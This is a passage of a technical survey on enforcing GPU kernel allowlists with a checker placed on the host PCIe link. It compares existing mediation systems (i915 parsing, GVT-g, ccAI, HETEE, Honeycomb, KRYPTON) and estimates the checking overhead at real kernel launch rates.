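The parser described in Volkin (2013) rejects commands reserved for the driver, checks register accesses against an allowlist, and rejects commands that use privileged memory. Its tables list only the commands that need attention, and it skips most others after working out their length. This is reasonable when the dangerous commands are few and Intel's own developers know them all, but a link checker for NVIDIA GPUs does not have that advantage.

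The privileged setting turns off the hardware check, so if a program changed a batch after the driver parsed it, the GPU would execute the change unchecked. In *Command parser batch buffer copy* (Volkin, 2014), the driver copies each batch into a buffer owned by the operating-system kernel, and the GPU executes the copy. The driver also manages the address mappings so that the program cannot access the copy.

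Copying also solved a problem with batch lengths. Volkin explains in *drm/i915* that the parser could not rely on a length supplied by the program, because the GPU might execute commands beyond the part the parser had inspected. Once the driver copied the batch, it could fill the space after the copied part with commands that do nothing. A link checker must likewise inspect exactly the range that the GPU will execute.

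When a batch jumps to another batch, the older version of the i915 parser does not follow the jump. It returns a special error code, and the driver submits the work without the privileged setting, so the hardware applies its own check. Legitimate programs often keep working this way. A link checker would have no such fallback, because an NVIDIA GPU has no allowlist of its own.

The parser was slow at first. Wilson (2015) reported in *cmdparser overhead reduction* that it still halved throughput on batches after a round of improvements. The slowdown varied with the type of work. On one Intel laptop processor, a benchmark that draws single dots ran at about a quarter of its maximum speed. This rose to 61% when the parser cached the last type of command it had looked up, since the same command often repeats. The same change raised a simple 3D demonstration from 93% of its maximum speed to 96%.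 Outside benchmarks, a user had reported missed deadlines in video decoding, which the patches prevented.

Wilson (2016), in *drm/i915/cmdparser*, found that the largest source of overhead on small batches was setting up memory mappings so that the parser could read the batch as one continuous block, rather than checking the commands. Keeping the mappings for reuse raised throughput on small batches by 80% on one processor and 140% on another, which brought a simple test within a factor of two of ideal performance. Kernel launches also tend to involve few commands, so small batches are the closer comparison. A link checker would not need these mappings, but it would have to read each segment over the link.

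Wilson's 2015 patches also tried to avoid the mappings by parsing one memory page at a time. The parser had to carry unfinished commands over to the next page, much as a link checker would have to carry them from one packet to the next. It copied each page into a temporary buffer and passed on only the commands it had verified. The extra work made a few large batches slower.

The Raspberry Pi's VC4 driver checks and copies a command list in a single pass. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it also replaces the program's buffer references with real addresses during this pass. The driver doesn't need to copy shaders because they are immutable, but a link checker cannot make code in GPU memory immutable without the GPU's help.

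NVIDIA's Tegra chips, which combine a CPU and GPU for mobile and embedded devices, have a unit called host1x that feeds commands to graphics and video hardware. Its optional software firewall checks that each command is for a hardware unit the program may use, and inspects writes to registers that hold memory addresses. The patch *gpu* (Merilainen, 2013) fixed a gap between check and use in this firewall by copying the buffers before checking them. In a later version by Perttunen (2021), the driver also logs a warning with the reason when it rejects a buffer. Such a warning would be useful in a link checker, because a refused launch could otherwise look like a hardware fault.

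### How GVT-g mediates a whole GPU

Intel's GVT-g comes closer to what a link checker would need. It lets several virtual machines share one Intel GPU, and each machine runs an ordinary graphics driver that it may have modified. Project ACRN's *GVT-g high-level design* describes the path of a submission:

1. The virtual machine's driver writes to the register that submits work.
2. The hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, intercepts the write and passes it to GVT-g.
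3. GVT-g scans the command buffer, makes a shadow copy, and creates a shadow version of the saved GPU state that goes with it.
4. GVT-g submits the shadow version through the host's i915 driver.
5. When the GPU has finished, GVT-g copies any changed state back and sends the virtual machine an interrupt.

GVT-g also keeps shadow page tables, which are the only ones the GPU uses. It write-protects the virtual machine's own tables, so any attempt to change them causes a fault, and GVT-g then updates the shadow tables.

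GVT-g intercepts the less frequent operations and leaves the rest alone. In a set of 3D benchmarks, programs accessed command buffers hundreds of thousands of times per second, but page tables and registers only tens of thousands of times. Project ACRN describes the resulting performance as near-native but gives no figure for the overhead. Parts of the same document describe the GPU executing the virtual machine's command buffer directly, so it is not entirely clear which commands GVT-g copies.

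One of GVT-g's main tools is write protection. The hypervisor controls the CPU's memory protection, so it can stop a virtual machine from writing to a page. A processor interposed on the host link cannot write-protect host memory, so it would have to copy the tables into its own memory or check each part of them when the GPU reads it.

### Why newer drivers parse less

GPUs with their own memory protection have made much of this parsing unnecessary. For example, Amiri Sani and colleagues moved the code that manages the GPU's memory and other resources into an untrusted library inside each application, and left only the code that keeps applications apart in the operating-system kernel. On an AMD Radeon HD 6450, this reduced the trusted code by about 35% and the attack surface by about 84%, with no loss of performance. On Intel's ninth-generation graphics, the i915 parser leaves command security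 to the GPU and checks only register accesses.

The parsers still exist. The Linux kernel's *GPU Driver Documentation* has an entry for batch parsing in i915, but none for Intel's newer xe driver.

Hardware memory protection does little to enforce a kernel allowlist. It keeps one program out of another's memory, but the owner controls the page tables, and an unapproved kernel can run entirely within its own program's memory. A link checker would therefore have to reintroduce the kind of parsing that GPU makers have been removing, and apply it to more complicated commands.

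### Which combination closes the gap?

The most complete solution is to keep the real queue in the checker's memory, as GVT-g does with its shadow copies. When the owner's driver creates a channel, the checker would change the request to point the GPU to a GPFIFO, USERD and pushbuffer in the checker's own memory. The driver would write to a stand-in queue. For each submission, the checker would copy the new entries and commands once, inspect the copy, add it to the real queue and ring the doorbell.

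An extra write by the owner to the doorbell or to FORCE_PENDING would then do no harm, because the real queue would contain only approved work. Raising GP_PUT in the stand-in queue would only signal to the checker that there was something new to inspect.

Keeping the queue in the checker's memory also protects it from changes by a GPU. On the A40, a running kernel or another GPU might be able to change a GPFIFO in GPU memory without sending anything over the host link. Every access to the checker's memory has to go through the checker, which can block all writes to the queue. The launch descriptor could go there too, if the GPU accepts one outside its own memory.

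The kernel's code has to stay in GPU memory, since fetching instructions over PCIe would probably be far too slow. The page tables and the channel's saved state, which contains the address of the GPFIFO, may also be there. If a running kernel could change that address, it could direct the GPU to a different queue. Closing this part of the gap requires write protection inside the GPU that the owner cannot remove.

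This approach makes the checker much more complicated. It has to intercept channel creation, maintain two versions of each queue, manage memory for the copies, follow the PCIe ordering rules and report refusals in a form that drivers can handle. This is a large part of what a GPU hypervisor does, and the checker would have to do it on the small processor that Petrie and Aarne want outsiders to be able to audit.

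A cooperating driver that sent only short launch requests would avoid much of this work. The checker would read each request once and write the commands itself, so the GPU would never fetch commands that the owner had written.

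## What have systems that already mediate GPU traffic shown?

Researchers have built several systems that sit between programs and an accelerator and control what passes. Most are for confidential computing, which protects a cloud customer's data and models from the provider that runs the machine. Others let several applications share one GPU. These systems provide measurements of mediation's overhead, and one restricts which kernels may run. None had to stop a machine's owner from running their own work, so only some of the results apply to an admission gate.

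### A packet filter in front of the accelerator

In *ccAI*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) put a device where an interposed processor would go, between the server and the accelerator. Their prototype is an Intel FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable logic, that connects to the server over PCIe. Every packet to or from the accelerator passes through the FPGA.

The customer's programs and the accelerator's driver run in a confidential virtual machine, which the CPU protects from the hypervisor and the host's operating system. A small module in the virtual machine, the Adaptor, encrypts data for the accelerator. The FPGA decrypts this data and encrypts the results it sends back. The accelerator needs no encryption hardware of its own, so the method works with older models such as NVIDIA's A100.

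The FPGA compares each packet's header with two tables of rules. The first table drops packets of the wrong type or from an unauthorised sender. For the remaining packets, the second table uses the packet type, sender, receiver and address range to choose a treatment:

- For user data, model parameters and results, the FPGA encrypts or decrypts the contents and verifies that nobody has altered them.
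- For less sensitive writes, such as register values, it leaves the contents readable but checks their integrity. It can also check particular values, such as the register that points to the accelerator's page table.
- It passes interrupts and reads of non-sensitive information through unchanged.

Each rule takes 32 bytes, and the prototype reserves 4 KB, enough for 128 rules. The filter uses about 5% of the FPGA logic that the device occupies, while the encryption and integrity checks use about 80%.

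In the design that Wang and colleagues describe, the FPGA filter handles commands and kernel code according to their addresses, like any other data. It does not parse pushbuffers, follow launch descriptors or compare kernels with a list. This is why the same design works with different accelerators. The researchers ran it with the A100, two other NVIDIA GPUs (a T4 and an RTX 4090-series card), a Tenstorrent N150d and an Enflame S60, without changing the makers' drivers.

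ccAI therefore supports Petrie and Aarne's black-box claim for encryption and for filtering by address, but not for identifying kernels. Its filter could still be the first stage of a launch checker, though. A doorbell has a known address, so a rule could pick out doorbell writes and send them to a slower processor for inspection, while most other packets continued without delay.

The measured overhead was low. On an A100 running the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model, the system added 0.05% to 0.71% to the total response time when the model handled one request at a time, and 5.2% to 5.7% when it handled 24 or more at once. Wang and colleagues give an overall range of 0.05% to 5.67%, although in one test the time to the first word of output rose by 6.13%. Across nine language models, the largest slowdown was 4.76%. In a simpler comparison on five accelerators, the slowdown was 2.4%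 or less on each.

An earlier version was eight to ten times slower. Its Adaptor repeatedly queried the FPGA for the address and size of each transfer, and sent a separate notification for each piece of data it had encrypted. In the final version, the FPGA writes the details of many transfers into a buffer in the virtual machine's memory, where the Adaptor can read them locally. The Adaptor then sends one notification for a whole region of data. The final version also uses the CPU's encryption instructions and extra CPU threads. The researchers measured these changes together, so it is unclear how much each one helped.

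A launch checker could have the same problem. Each of its reads, from the queue entry to the launch descriptor, depends on the one before, so the reads are harder to batch than ccAI's transfers.

ccAI's prototype needs one FPGA per accelerator and supports only accelerators that connect through standard PCIe. It does not support GPUs on NVIDIA's SXM connector, which many Hopper servers use. Wang and colleagues think they could adapt it if the connector carried packets in an open format with readable headers.

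### Moving the driver off the host

*Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) proposes removing the GPU driver from the host. Its design, HETEE, places the GPUs and a separate controller computer behind a PCIe switch, all inside a tamper-resistant box. In secure mode, the switch connects the GPUs to the controller, and the host cannot address the GPUs.

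The host sends encrypted, signed tasks to a queue in the controller's memory. A command task contains a program, and a data task contains its input. The controller verifies and decrypts each task, runs the program with its own copy of CUDA and the GPU driver, and returns encrypted results.

This arrangement would make kernels much easier to identify. The controller's own driver creates the channels, page tables and pushbuffers, so the controller would not have to reconstruct them from packets. It could hash each kernel as the driver loaded it and refuse any not on the allowlist. The arrangement would also close most of the check-to-use gap, because the host could not write to the queues.

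The drawback is that an authority would have to trust a lot of software. HETEE's controller runs Linux, CUDA, a GPU driver and frameworks such as TensorFlow. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be small and open-source, but NVIDIA's user-mode driver is neither. The task's program also runs on the controller, separated from other tasks only by Linux containers. A hostile owner could send a program that tries to break out of its container and submit commands to the GPU directly.

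HETEE would need some changes before it could enforce an allowlist. The signature on a task shows which user sent it, so an owner could sign a forbidden program. The controller would have to require the approving authority's signature as well. HETEE would also have to stop returning GPUs to the host's direct control when no secure task needs them.

Handing a GPU over safely takes time because the controller has to clear whatever the last program left behind. On an NVIDIA Titan X, Zhu and colleagues needed 44 milliseconds to clear the 12 GB of main GPU memory with their own program. NVIDIA's reset tool took 975 milliseconds, and they could not establish whether it cleared everything. Only switching off the power was certain to clear everything, and that took minutes. A launch checker that lost its records and had to reset the GPU would face a similar choice between speed and certainty.

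The HETEE prototype had four Tesla M40 GPUs and a controller built on an FPGA board with a 600 MHz Arm processor. The researchers found no CUDA software for that processor, so the controller decrypted each task and sent it back to the host, whose CPU operated the GPU. The experiment therefore estimates HETEE's speed but does not show that the host was locked out.

On six image-recognition networks, throughput fell by an average of 12.34% during classification and 9.87% during training. A single classification task took an average of 121.4% longer. Copying tasks and results between the controller and the host accounted for 14.6% of the total time, but the full design would avoid this copying. Much of the remaining delay came from moving tasks between queues, and the researchers expect faster notifications to reduce it.

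The controller could also become a bottleneck. On AlexNet, a small network, with batches of 16 images, four unprotected GPUs were 57% faster than one. Under HETEE, four GPUs were hardly faster than one and reached only 61% of the speed of a single unprotected GPU. According to Zhu and colleagues, the GPUs finished AlexNet's short computations too quickly for the rest of the system to keep them supplied. Larger networks scaled much better. Short kernels are likely to be the hardest case for a launch checker too.

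Zhu and colleagues estimated that the extra hardware for eight GPUs (a controller, switches and circuit boards) would cost $2,779. That is about 4% of the roughly $69,600 that eight Tesla V100s would have cost at the prices they used.

### A controller for a whole rack

*Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale*, by Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues, criticises HETEE because all traffic has to pass through its controller. Their controller guards only the devices in a rack that have no confidential-computing features. Newer devices communicate directly, using their own encryption.

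For each job, the controller keeps a table entry with an encryption key and the job's devices. When one older device sends data to another behind the same controller, the controller blocks the transfer unless both belong to the same job. It also encrypts traffic between these devices and the customer's confidential virtual machine. It does not examine kernels. The customer lists the programs for each device before the job starts. The controller assigns each older device to only one customer at a time.

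Dhar and colleagues acknowledge two limits that also apply to a checker on the host link. A provider can reconfigure a modern accelerator, for instance by repartitioning its memory, and bus traffic does not reveal the resulting configuration. The controller also cannot observe what a device is executing, because the device works independently once it has its commands. The design therefore resets older devices to their factory configuration before each job and keeps them in a container that detects tampering.

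The results come from real devices, simulations and a chip design that the researchers laid out but did not manufacture. The chip would measure 0.46 square millimetres in a 28-nanometre process and run at 870 MHz. The workloads used simulated solid-state drives, a Redis database server and Huawei Ascend AI accelerators, but no GPU. Overheads averaged between 1.5% and 5%.

The paper gives the controller's latency as 1.15 nanoseconds, but that is only one clock cycle at 870 MHz. The 3.585 microseconds the controller needed to check and encrypt or decrypt a 4 KiB block is a more useful figure. In the AI test with the largest overhead, 5.3%, the controller took 11.28 microseconds, while the accelerator computed for 11.76 milliseconds. The controller therefore added only about 0.1%, and most of the overhead probably came from software encryption in the virtual machine. An admission gate that did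 not have to keep data secret could avoid that encryption overhead.

### Checking kernels before they can run

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), built for an AMD RX 6900 XT, comes closest to kernel admission. It lets customers who distrust each other share a GPU by running only kernels it has shown to be safe. It is software on the host CPU, with no device on the link.

Honeycomb has two monitors. The first runs inside each application's confidential virtual machine, with more privilege than that machine's operating-system kernel, and controls the application's command queue. The second is a small hypervisor beneath the GPU driver's virtual machine. It inspects the driver's register accesses and records which application owns each page of GPU memory. The application, the compiler, the driver and the host's operating system are all untrusted in this design.

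In Honeycomb, a program called the validator analyses a kernel's machine code before the kernel can run. Honeycomb divides the GPU's virtual address space into regions. Application kernels may write only to a private region, and code and arguments are kept in other regions. For every instruction that accesses memory, the validator works out a formula for the address and calculates the range of values the address can take.

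Mai and colleagues illustrate this with a kernel that fills an array with one value. It runs with up to 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes 4 bytes at

address = base + 4 × (256 × block number + thread number),

where base is an argument that gives the start of the array. Block numbers go up to 127 and thread numbers up to 255, so the last write begins 131,068 bytes after base and ends at 131,072. The validator does not know base in advance. It can still prove that every write stays in the private region if base is more than 131,076 bytes below the region's upper limit. This condition on the argument, together with the limits on the launch size, is called a precondition.

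Loading and launching a kernel then works as follows:

1. The application calls AMD's usual function for loading GPU code, and the call switches the CPU into the first monitor.
2. The monitor validates the kernel, copies it into protected memory and stores its preconditions.
3. To launch the kernel, the application calls the usual launch function, which also switches into the monitor.
4. The monitor compares the arguments and launch size with the preconditions. If they all hold, it writes the launch into the command queue.

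The application cannot access the queue, and its kernels cannot change the validated code, so this also closes the check-to-use gap for launches.

Kernels are easiest to validate when the memory addresses they use follow simple formulas, as in matrix multiplication. This operation dominates in models such as the language model BERT and the image classifier ResNet18, whose kernels needed no extra checks. The validator cannot bound an access such as a[b[i]], where one array supplies the position in another, so the developer has to add a check to the kernel. NanoGPT, a small program for training language models, needed 44 of these checks in its sorting kernels, which accounted for less than 0.02% of its running time.

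The validator rejects self-modifying code and jumps to destinations that the kernel calculates while running. It also rejected some harmless kernels that the compiler had optimised into a form it did not recognise, so the researchers had to rewrite them. NanoGPT's kernels needed 1,529 preconditions, but a script could generate many of them. Getting PyTorch to use the validated kernels was harder, and the researchers eventually changed the software underneath PyTorch to load them.

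Honeycomb validates kernels once, when the application loads. This took at most about 30 milliseconds per kernel, and 162 milliseconds for all of NanoGPT's kernels. At launch, checking a matrix multiplication kernel's preconditions required 41 comparisons, which took about 0.04 microseconds. Mediation added about 8 microseconds to each launch in that test. For an empty kernel, the average launch time rose from 13.15 to 25.06 microseconds. The comparisons therefore accounted for a tiny part of the delay, and switching into the monitor and handling the queue probably caused most of it.

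Across 23 applications, running time under Honeycomb ranged from 0.89 to 1.27 times the baseline. BERT was 2% slower and NanoGPT no slower. Some applications became faster because Honeycomb uses a simpler driver, so these figures do not isolate the slowdown caused by mediation. Protecting transfers slowed a graph-search benchmark by 42% because it made 108,000 transfers of only 400 bytes each. A check in an inner loop made another benchmark 19% slower, but moving the check out of that loop eliminated the slowdown.

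The prototype did not yet have AMD's hardware protection turned on for the virtual machine containing the driver, because of difficulties connecting the GPU to it. The measurements therefore exclude any overhead from that protection.

### How Honeycomb could strengthen an allowlist

Honeycomb's validator accepts any kernel that stays within its permitted memory, including one that an AI agreement might forbid. It does not compare kernels with an allowlist. But allowlists have a serious weakness on current GPUs, because an approved kernel can write unapproved code into GPU memory, and Honeycomb's analysis could help with this.

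In the earlier list-adding example, a precondition on the output address would prevent this by keeping the output away from memory that holds code. The authority could do the complicated analysis by running the validator when it approved a kernel, and publish the preconditions next to the hash. The checker on the link would then need only a few dozen comparisons per launch.

The preconditions refer to virtual addresses, but the owner could map the same physical memory at two of them. Honeycomb's second monitor prevents this. On the RX 6900 XT, the driver keeps the page tables in GPU memory and updates them with MMIO writes, which the monitor intercepts. A checker in front of that GPU would receive the same updates as PCIe writes, so this part of Honeycomb could plausibly move to the link. NVIDIA GPUs have other ways to update page tables, which a checker would also have to cover.

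Honeycomb also shows how to constrain a GPU without full documentation. Mai and colleagues found no public description of how the RX 6900 XT starts up, so they recorded the register accesses on an ordinary system, studied the driver's source code and built a model of the permitted sequence. The monitor then made the driver follow that sequence. This work uncovered five security bugs in AMD's driver, which AMD's developers confirmed and fixed. An interposed processor could restrict start-up traffic in the same way, by blocking every register access outside the model.

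The amount of trusted code is also encouraging. Honeycomb has about 83,000 lines of trusted software, more than half of which are in Rust's runtime library. The validator has about 12,300. The total is much less than the roughly 1.5 million lines the researchers counted for the relevant parts of Linux, though still a lot to audit.

### Interception for GPU sharing

*Efficient Performance-Aware GPU Sharing with Compatibility and Isolation through Kernel Space Interception* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes KRYPTON, which intercepts GPU command buffers in the operating-system kernel and gives each application a virtual GPU. Earlier sharing systems instead worked inside the applications' own processes. They supported only CUDA software, and a crash in one application could disrupt the others on the same GPU.

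Ordinary launches bypass the operating-system kernel, so intercepting them there requires a change such as the shadow page that Yan and colleagues used. A scheduler could use the same method to delay one application's work in favour of another's.

KRYPTON reduced the number of GPUs needed by 32.1% compared with the best earlier systems. This figure combines the overhead of interception with the benefit of better sharing, so the delay KRYPTON adds to each launch can't be determined from it. Still, it appears that interception can have low enough overhead for shared GPUs to remain worthwhile. A machine's owner could avoid KRYPTON by installing a different operating-system kernel.

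### The five systems compared

| System | Position | What it checks | What it trusts | Test hardware | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ccAI | FPGA between the host and the accelerator | Packet headers, data integrity and some register values | The customer's virtual machine, including the driver, and the accelerator's firmware | A100 and four other accelerators | 0.05–5.67% overhead, with one result of 6.13% |
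| HETEE | Separate computer behind a PCIe switch | Signatures on tasks | The controller's software, including the driver, and the accelerator's firmware | Four Tesla M40s | Throughput down 12.34% (inference) and 9.87% (training), single-task latency up 121.4% |
| Controller by Dhar and colleagues | Between older devices and the rest of the data centre | Source and destination of transfers | The customer's virtual machine and the devices' factory firmware | Ascend accelerators, simulated drives and a Redis server | 1.5–5% average overhead |
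| Honeycomb | Monitors on the host CPU | Machine code, arguments, launch size and the driver's register accesses | The CPU's protection of virtual machines, and the GPU's hardware and firmware | AMD RX 6900 XT | 0.89–1.27 times the normal running time, about 8 microseconds per launch |
| KRYPTON | The operating-system kernel | GPU command buffers | The operating-system kernel | Shared GPUs | 32.1% fewer GPUs |

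The percentages are not directly comparable because the workloads and baselines differ. Encryption also accounts for some of the overhead in the confidential-computing systems. In Honeycomb, it cut the peak speed of round-trip copies between the host and the GPU from 10.63 to 2.20 GB per second. An admission gate might not need encryption, but it would have to parse commands and follow addresses, which ccAI does not do. ccAI's low overhead is therefore good evidence that a device on the link can forward an accelerator's traffic at nearly full speed, but weak evidence about how much overhead inspecting every launch would add.

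### When the customer is the adversary

With confidential computing, a customer can respond to cheating simply by withholding data. The customer first asks for a signed report on the hardware and software, and sends the data only if the report is satisfactory. The report would show if a provider had removed ccAI's FPGA or started a server without Honeycomb's monitors.

An owner who wants to break an AI agreement already has the data and the model, so they could remove the protection, ignore the failed report and run the job. A gate against such an owner still needs the cryptographic pairing or the enclosure from the flexHEG proposal. The designs of ccAI, HETEE and the rack controller all include tamper protection, which is useful for governance, but the published tests measure speed and do not report attempts to break into the enclosures.

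The owner could also run a forbidden kernel under ccAI without tampering with the hardware. As an ordinary customer, the owner could start a genuine confidential virtual machine, pass every check and launch the kernel. The FPGA would then protect that job from outside interference. Authorised users can also change the filter's rules from inside the virtual machine. For ccAI to restrict which kernels may launch, a separate authority would have to control the rules, and the FPGA would have to treat the virtual machine as hostile.

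Honeycomb needs a smaller change because it already treats the application and the driver as untrusted. An authority could add an allowlist to the first monitor, alongside the preconditions. But the monitors run on the owner's CPU, so the scheme would depend on the CPU's protections against someone who possesses the server. It would also need to make the GPU reject commands from a CPU that isn't running the monitors.

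The confidential-computing systems do not try to prevent denial of service, in which an attacker stops the customer's work. That matters less for an admission gate, which is meant to refuse some work. An owner who disrupts the gate gains nothing as long as every failure stops launches. The gate would therefore have to block unchecked traffic even when it crashes, its buffer fills or it cannot read a packet.

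### Has anyone built a kernel gate on the link?

None of the five systems can identify individual GPU kernels from the host link without trusting the host. ccAI is on the link, but it trusts the virtual machine that launches the work and does not identify kernels. The rack controller has the same two limits. Honeycomb recognises validated GPU kernels and does not trust the host's operating system, but it runs on the host CPU. KRYPTON must trust the operating-system kernel.

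HETEE's full design is in the right position and assumes an untrusted host. Its controller could identify kernels as it loads them, but it does not, and the prototype left the GPU driver on the host. The shortest route to a working gate may be to finish HETEE's controller and add an allowlist with Honeycomb's preconditions. The owner's program would stay on the host and send the controller only requests to load kernels, launch them or copy data, so no untrusted program would run beside the driver on the controller.

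To try this with NVIDIA GPUs, a team would have to extend the validator, which currently supports only the machine code of one AMD generation. The controller would also need a driver that the authority trusts. Existing frameworks would have to send their requests to the controller, whereas ccAI works with unmodified applications and drivers. HETEE handed over whole tasks, so its measurements are weak evidence about a controller that has to answer a separate request for every launch.

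## How much time can a check take at real launch rates?

How much a check slows a workload depends on how often the host launches kernels and whether the GPU has other work to do while it waits. Token-by-token inference is a hard case because it runs very many short kernels.

### How many kernels run per second

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes the whole prompt at once (prefill) and then generates its answer one token at a time (decode). Each new token requires another pass through the network.

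*TaxBreak* (Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) counted launches on NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs, running PyTorch in "eager" mode, in which the CPU launches every kernel separately. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, needed about 844 launches per token, while OLMoE-1B/7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses a similar number of parameters per token, needed 9,305.

*Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (2026), a study of robot-control models, and *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (2026), which presents a system for writing GPU kernels in Rust, measured decode with CUDA graphs. A CUDA graph lets the host start a whole recorded set of kernels with one call, so these papers' figures give the rate at which the GPU runs kernels, which is much higher than the rate at which the host makes requests.

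| Work | GPU | Kernels | Time | Kernels per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, one token | H100 | 844 | 18.8 ms | 45,000 | Vellaisamy and colleagues |
| OLMoE-1B/7B, prompt of 512 tokens | H100 | 13,741 | 260.5 ms | 53,000 | Vellaisamy and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B, one token, with graphs | H100 | Well over 1,000 | 9.6 ms | Over 100,000 | *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* |
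| Qwen3-32B, one token, with graphs | B200 (Blackwell) | 838 | 12.3 ms | 68,000 | *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* |
| Qwen3-4B, one token, with graphs | RTX 5090 (Blackwell) | 437 | 5.9 ms | 75,000 | *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* |

In eager mode, the CPU limits the launch rate. For GPT-2 on an H200, Vellaisamy and colleagues found a host-side overhead of about 13.7 microseconds per kernel. PyTorch issues these launches from a single CPU thread, so it can launch roughly 73,000 kernels per second. The Rust system took 1.7 microseconds per launch on an RTX 5090, which would allow about 590,000 launches per second. A rate of 100,000 launches per second is therefore a reasonable planning figure for ordinary software, but a hostile owner could send several times as many.

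Training usually has longer kernels and a lower average launch rate. Recent launch counts for large-model training on Hopper or Blackwell are scarce, but *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports one for further training of DeepSeek-V4 on Huawei's Ascend accelerators. The trace has 206,503 launches and 39.84 seconds of computation, or about 5,200 launches per second of computation.

The launch rate sometimes rises well above that average. In the same trace, 58% of the launches finished in under 20 microseconds and together took only 2.2% of the time, so these short kernels ran at about 137,000 per second of computation. A checker that could only keep up with the average rate would delay the accelerator whenever it reached a long run of short kernels.

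Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse. *Eliminating Hidden Serialization in Multi-Node Megakernel Communication* (2026) cites counts of up to 550 launches per layer for the software package DeepSpeedMoE and 261 for Megatron-LM. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), CPU overhead often becomes the main bottleneck in training such models. Developers already work hard to reduce launch overhead, so they would notice a checker that added much to it.

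### Latency, throughput and queued work

Latency is the delay a check adds to one launch. Throughput is the number of launches the checker can process per second. A checker with long latency can still keep up if it works on several launches at once. At 100,000 launches per second and 20 microseconds per check, it needs an average of two checks in progress (100,000 × 0.00002).

Vellaisamy and colleagues launched an empty kernel on an idle GPU and found that the time from the CUDA call to the kernel's start was about 4.7 microseconds on the H100 and 4.5 on the H200. A check that took another 5 microseconds would roughly double this launch latency, but the program might hardly slow down.

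The CPU normally submits kernels without waiting for earlier ones to finish, so the checker can inspect queued kernels while the GPU runs an earlier one. For training, *Chopper* (2025) likewise counts no preparation delay for a kernel if the CPU launches it before the previous one ends. It found the larger delays at the start and end of each training iteration, when the queue was filling or emptying.

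The Qwen3-32B example shows how much this matters. Its 838 kernels take 12.3 milliseconds per token, an average of 14.6 microseconds each. Suppose that the CPU launched them individually and a checker held each one for 10 microseconds:

- If the CPU waits for each kernel to finish before it launches the next, the program pays for every check. That adds 8.4 milliseconds per token, or 68%.
- If the CPU submits all 838 kernels and waits once at the end, most checks happen while the GPU is busy. The unavoidable delay is 10 microseconds per token, or 0.08%.

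A checker that handled one launch at a time could still fall behind during a run of very short kernels, then would catch up during longer ones. While it was behind, the GPU would stay busy only if enough approved launches were already queued.

Measurements without a checker show the same pattern. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* reproduced the timing of the Qwen3 decode steps on an RTX 5090 and found that waiting after every kernel made them 33–38% slower. With one wait per token, separate launches and graphs differed in time by at most 2%.

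Queued work hides less of the launch delay when the GPU is fast and the kernels are short. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on several GPUs, one request at a time. On an H100, graphs cut the time per token from 14.83 to 11.78 milliseconds by removing launch overhead. On the much slower L4, graphs made decode only 2.8% faster. Measurements on older GPUs may therefore understate how much a check would slow a current one.

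*Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) estimates that launches would account for 29.9% of decode time for Llama-3-8B but only 1.3% of prefill time. The estimate assumes that each launch takes 5 microseconds and never overlaps with running kernels. It shows that a delay could slow decode the most, but good queuing would hide much of that delay.

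A checker on the host link, unlike one on the CPU, can hold a launch while the CPU prepares the next one, because PCIe writes get no reply. If two launches leave the CPU 20 microseconds apart and each spends 5 microseconds in the checker, they still reach the GPU 20 microseconds apart, so the delay does not accumulate, even if the GPU sits idle between them. It does accumulate when the CPU waits for a result, or when a driver reads from the GPU before each launch and the read has to wait behind a held write.

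Delays add up when the check runs on the CPU thread that launches the kernels. At OLMoE's 9,305 launches per token, a 1-microsecond check would add 9.3 milliseconds, about 4% of the roughly 210 milliseconds that a token took on the H100. A delay like Honeycomb's 8 microseconds per launch would add about 35%.

### What the parts of a check cost

No link checker exists yet to measure, so the table assumes round numbers for most parts of the check. The last column shows how many times per second one processor core could complete each part if it did nothing else.

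| Part of the check | Time | Core time per second at 100,000 launches | Limit per core |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table lookup | 50 nanoseconds (assumed) | 5 ms (0.5%) | 20 million |
| Twenty lookups | 1 microsecond (assumed) | 100 ms (10%) | 1 million |
| Parsing 336 bytes of commands | 0.34 microseconds (assuming 1 byte per nanosecond) | 34 ms (3.4%) | 3 million |
| Comparing arguments with 41 limits | 0.04 microseconds (measured in Honeycomb) | 4 ms (0.4%) | 25 million |
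| Hashing a 40 KiB kernel | 41 microseconds (assuming 1 GB per second) | 4.1 seconds | 24,000 |
| Verifying a public-key signature | 50 microseconds (assumed) | 5 seconds | 20,000 |

The hashing speed is close to that of the rack controller by Dhar and colleagues, which did similar work, checking and encrypting or decrypting data at about 1.1 GB per second. A dedicated hashing circuit could be much faster.

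Checking a launch takes many lookups because the checker has to find the channel, translate several addresses and consult the map of approved code. Page tables have several levels, so one translation can take several lookups. Assuming twenty lookups per launch, the lookups, parsing and argument checks take about 1.4 microseconds in total. At 100,000 launches per second, checking would use 14% of one core. The core could handle about 700,000 launches per second, slightly more than the Rust system can send.

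The total leaves out the time spent waiting for data from host memory. Those waits add latency, but the checker can work on another launch in the meantime. The core's speed matters more, because the small, auditable processor that Petrie and Aarne want could be much slower than a server CPU. At a tenth of the assumed speed, it would take 1.4 seconds to check one second of launches, so the designers would have to add a second core or do the lookups in dedicated hardware.

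A single core cannot hash and check signatures at every launch, because the two together would take 9.1 seconds of processor time for every second of launches. Ten cores could keep up in principle, but each launch would still wait 91 microseconds, far longer than many kernels run.

### What to do once per kernel

The slow steps need to happen only once for each kernel, as long as its code stays unchanged. Programs use few different kernels. OLMoE made 93,053 launches while generating ten tokens, but Vellaisamy and colleagues found only 222 kernel names among them, an average of 419 launches per name. The Llama models used 76 or 77 names.

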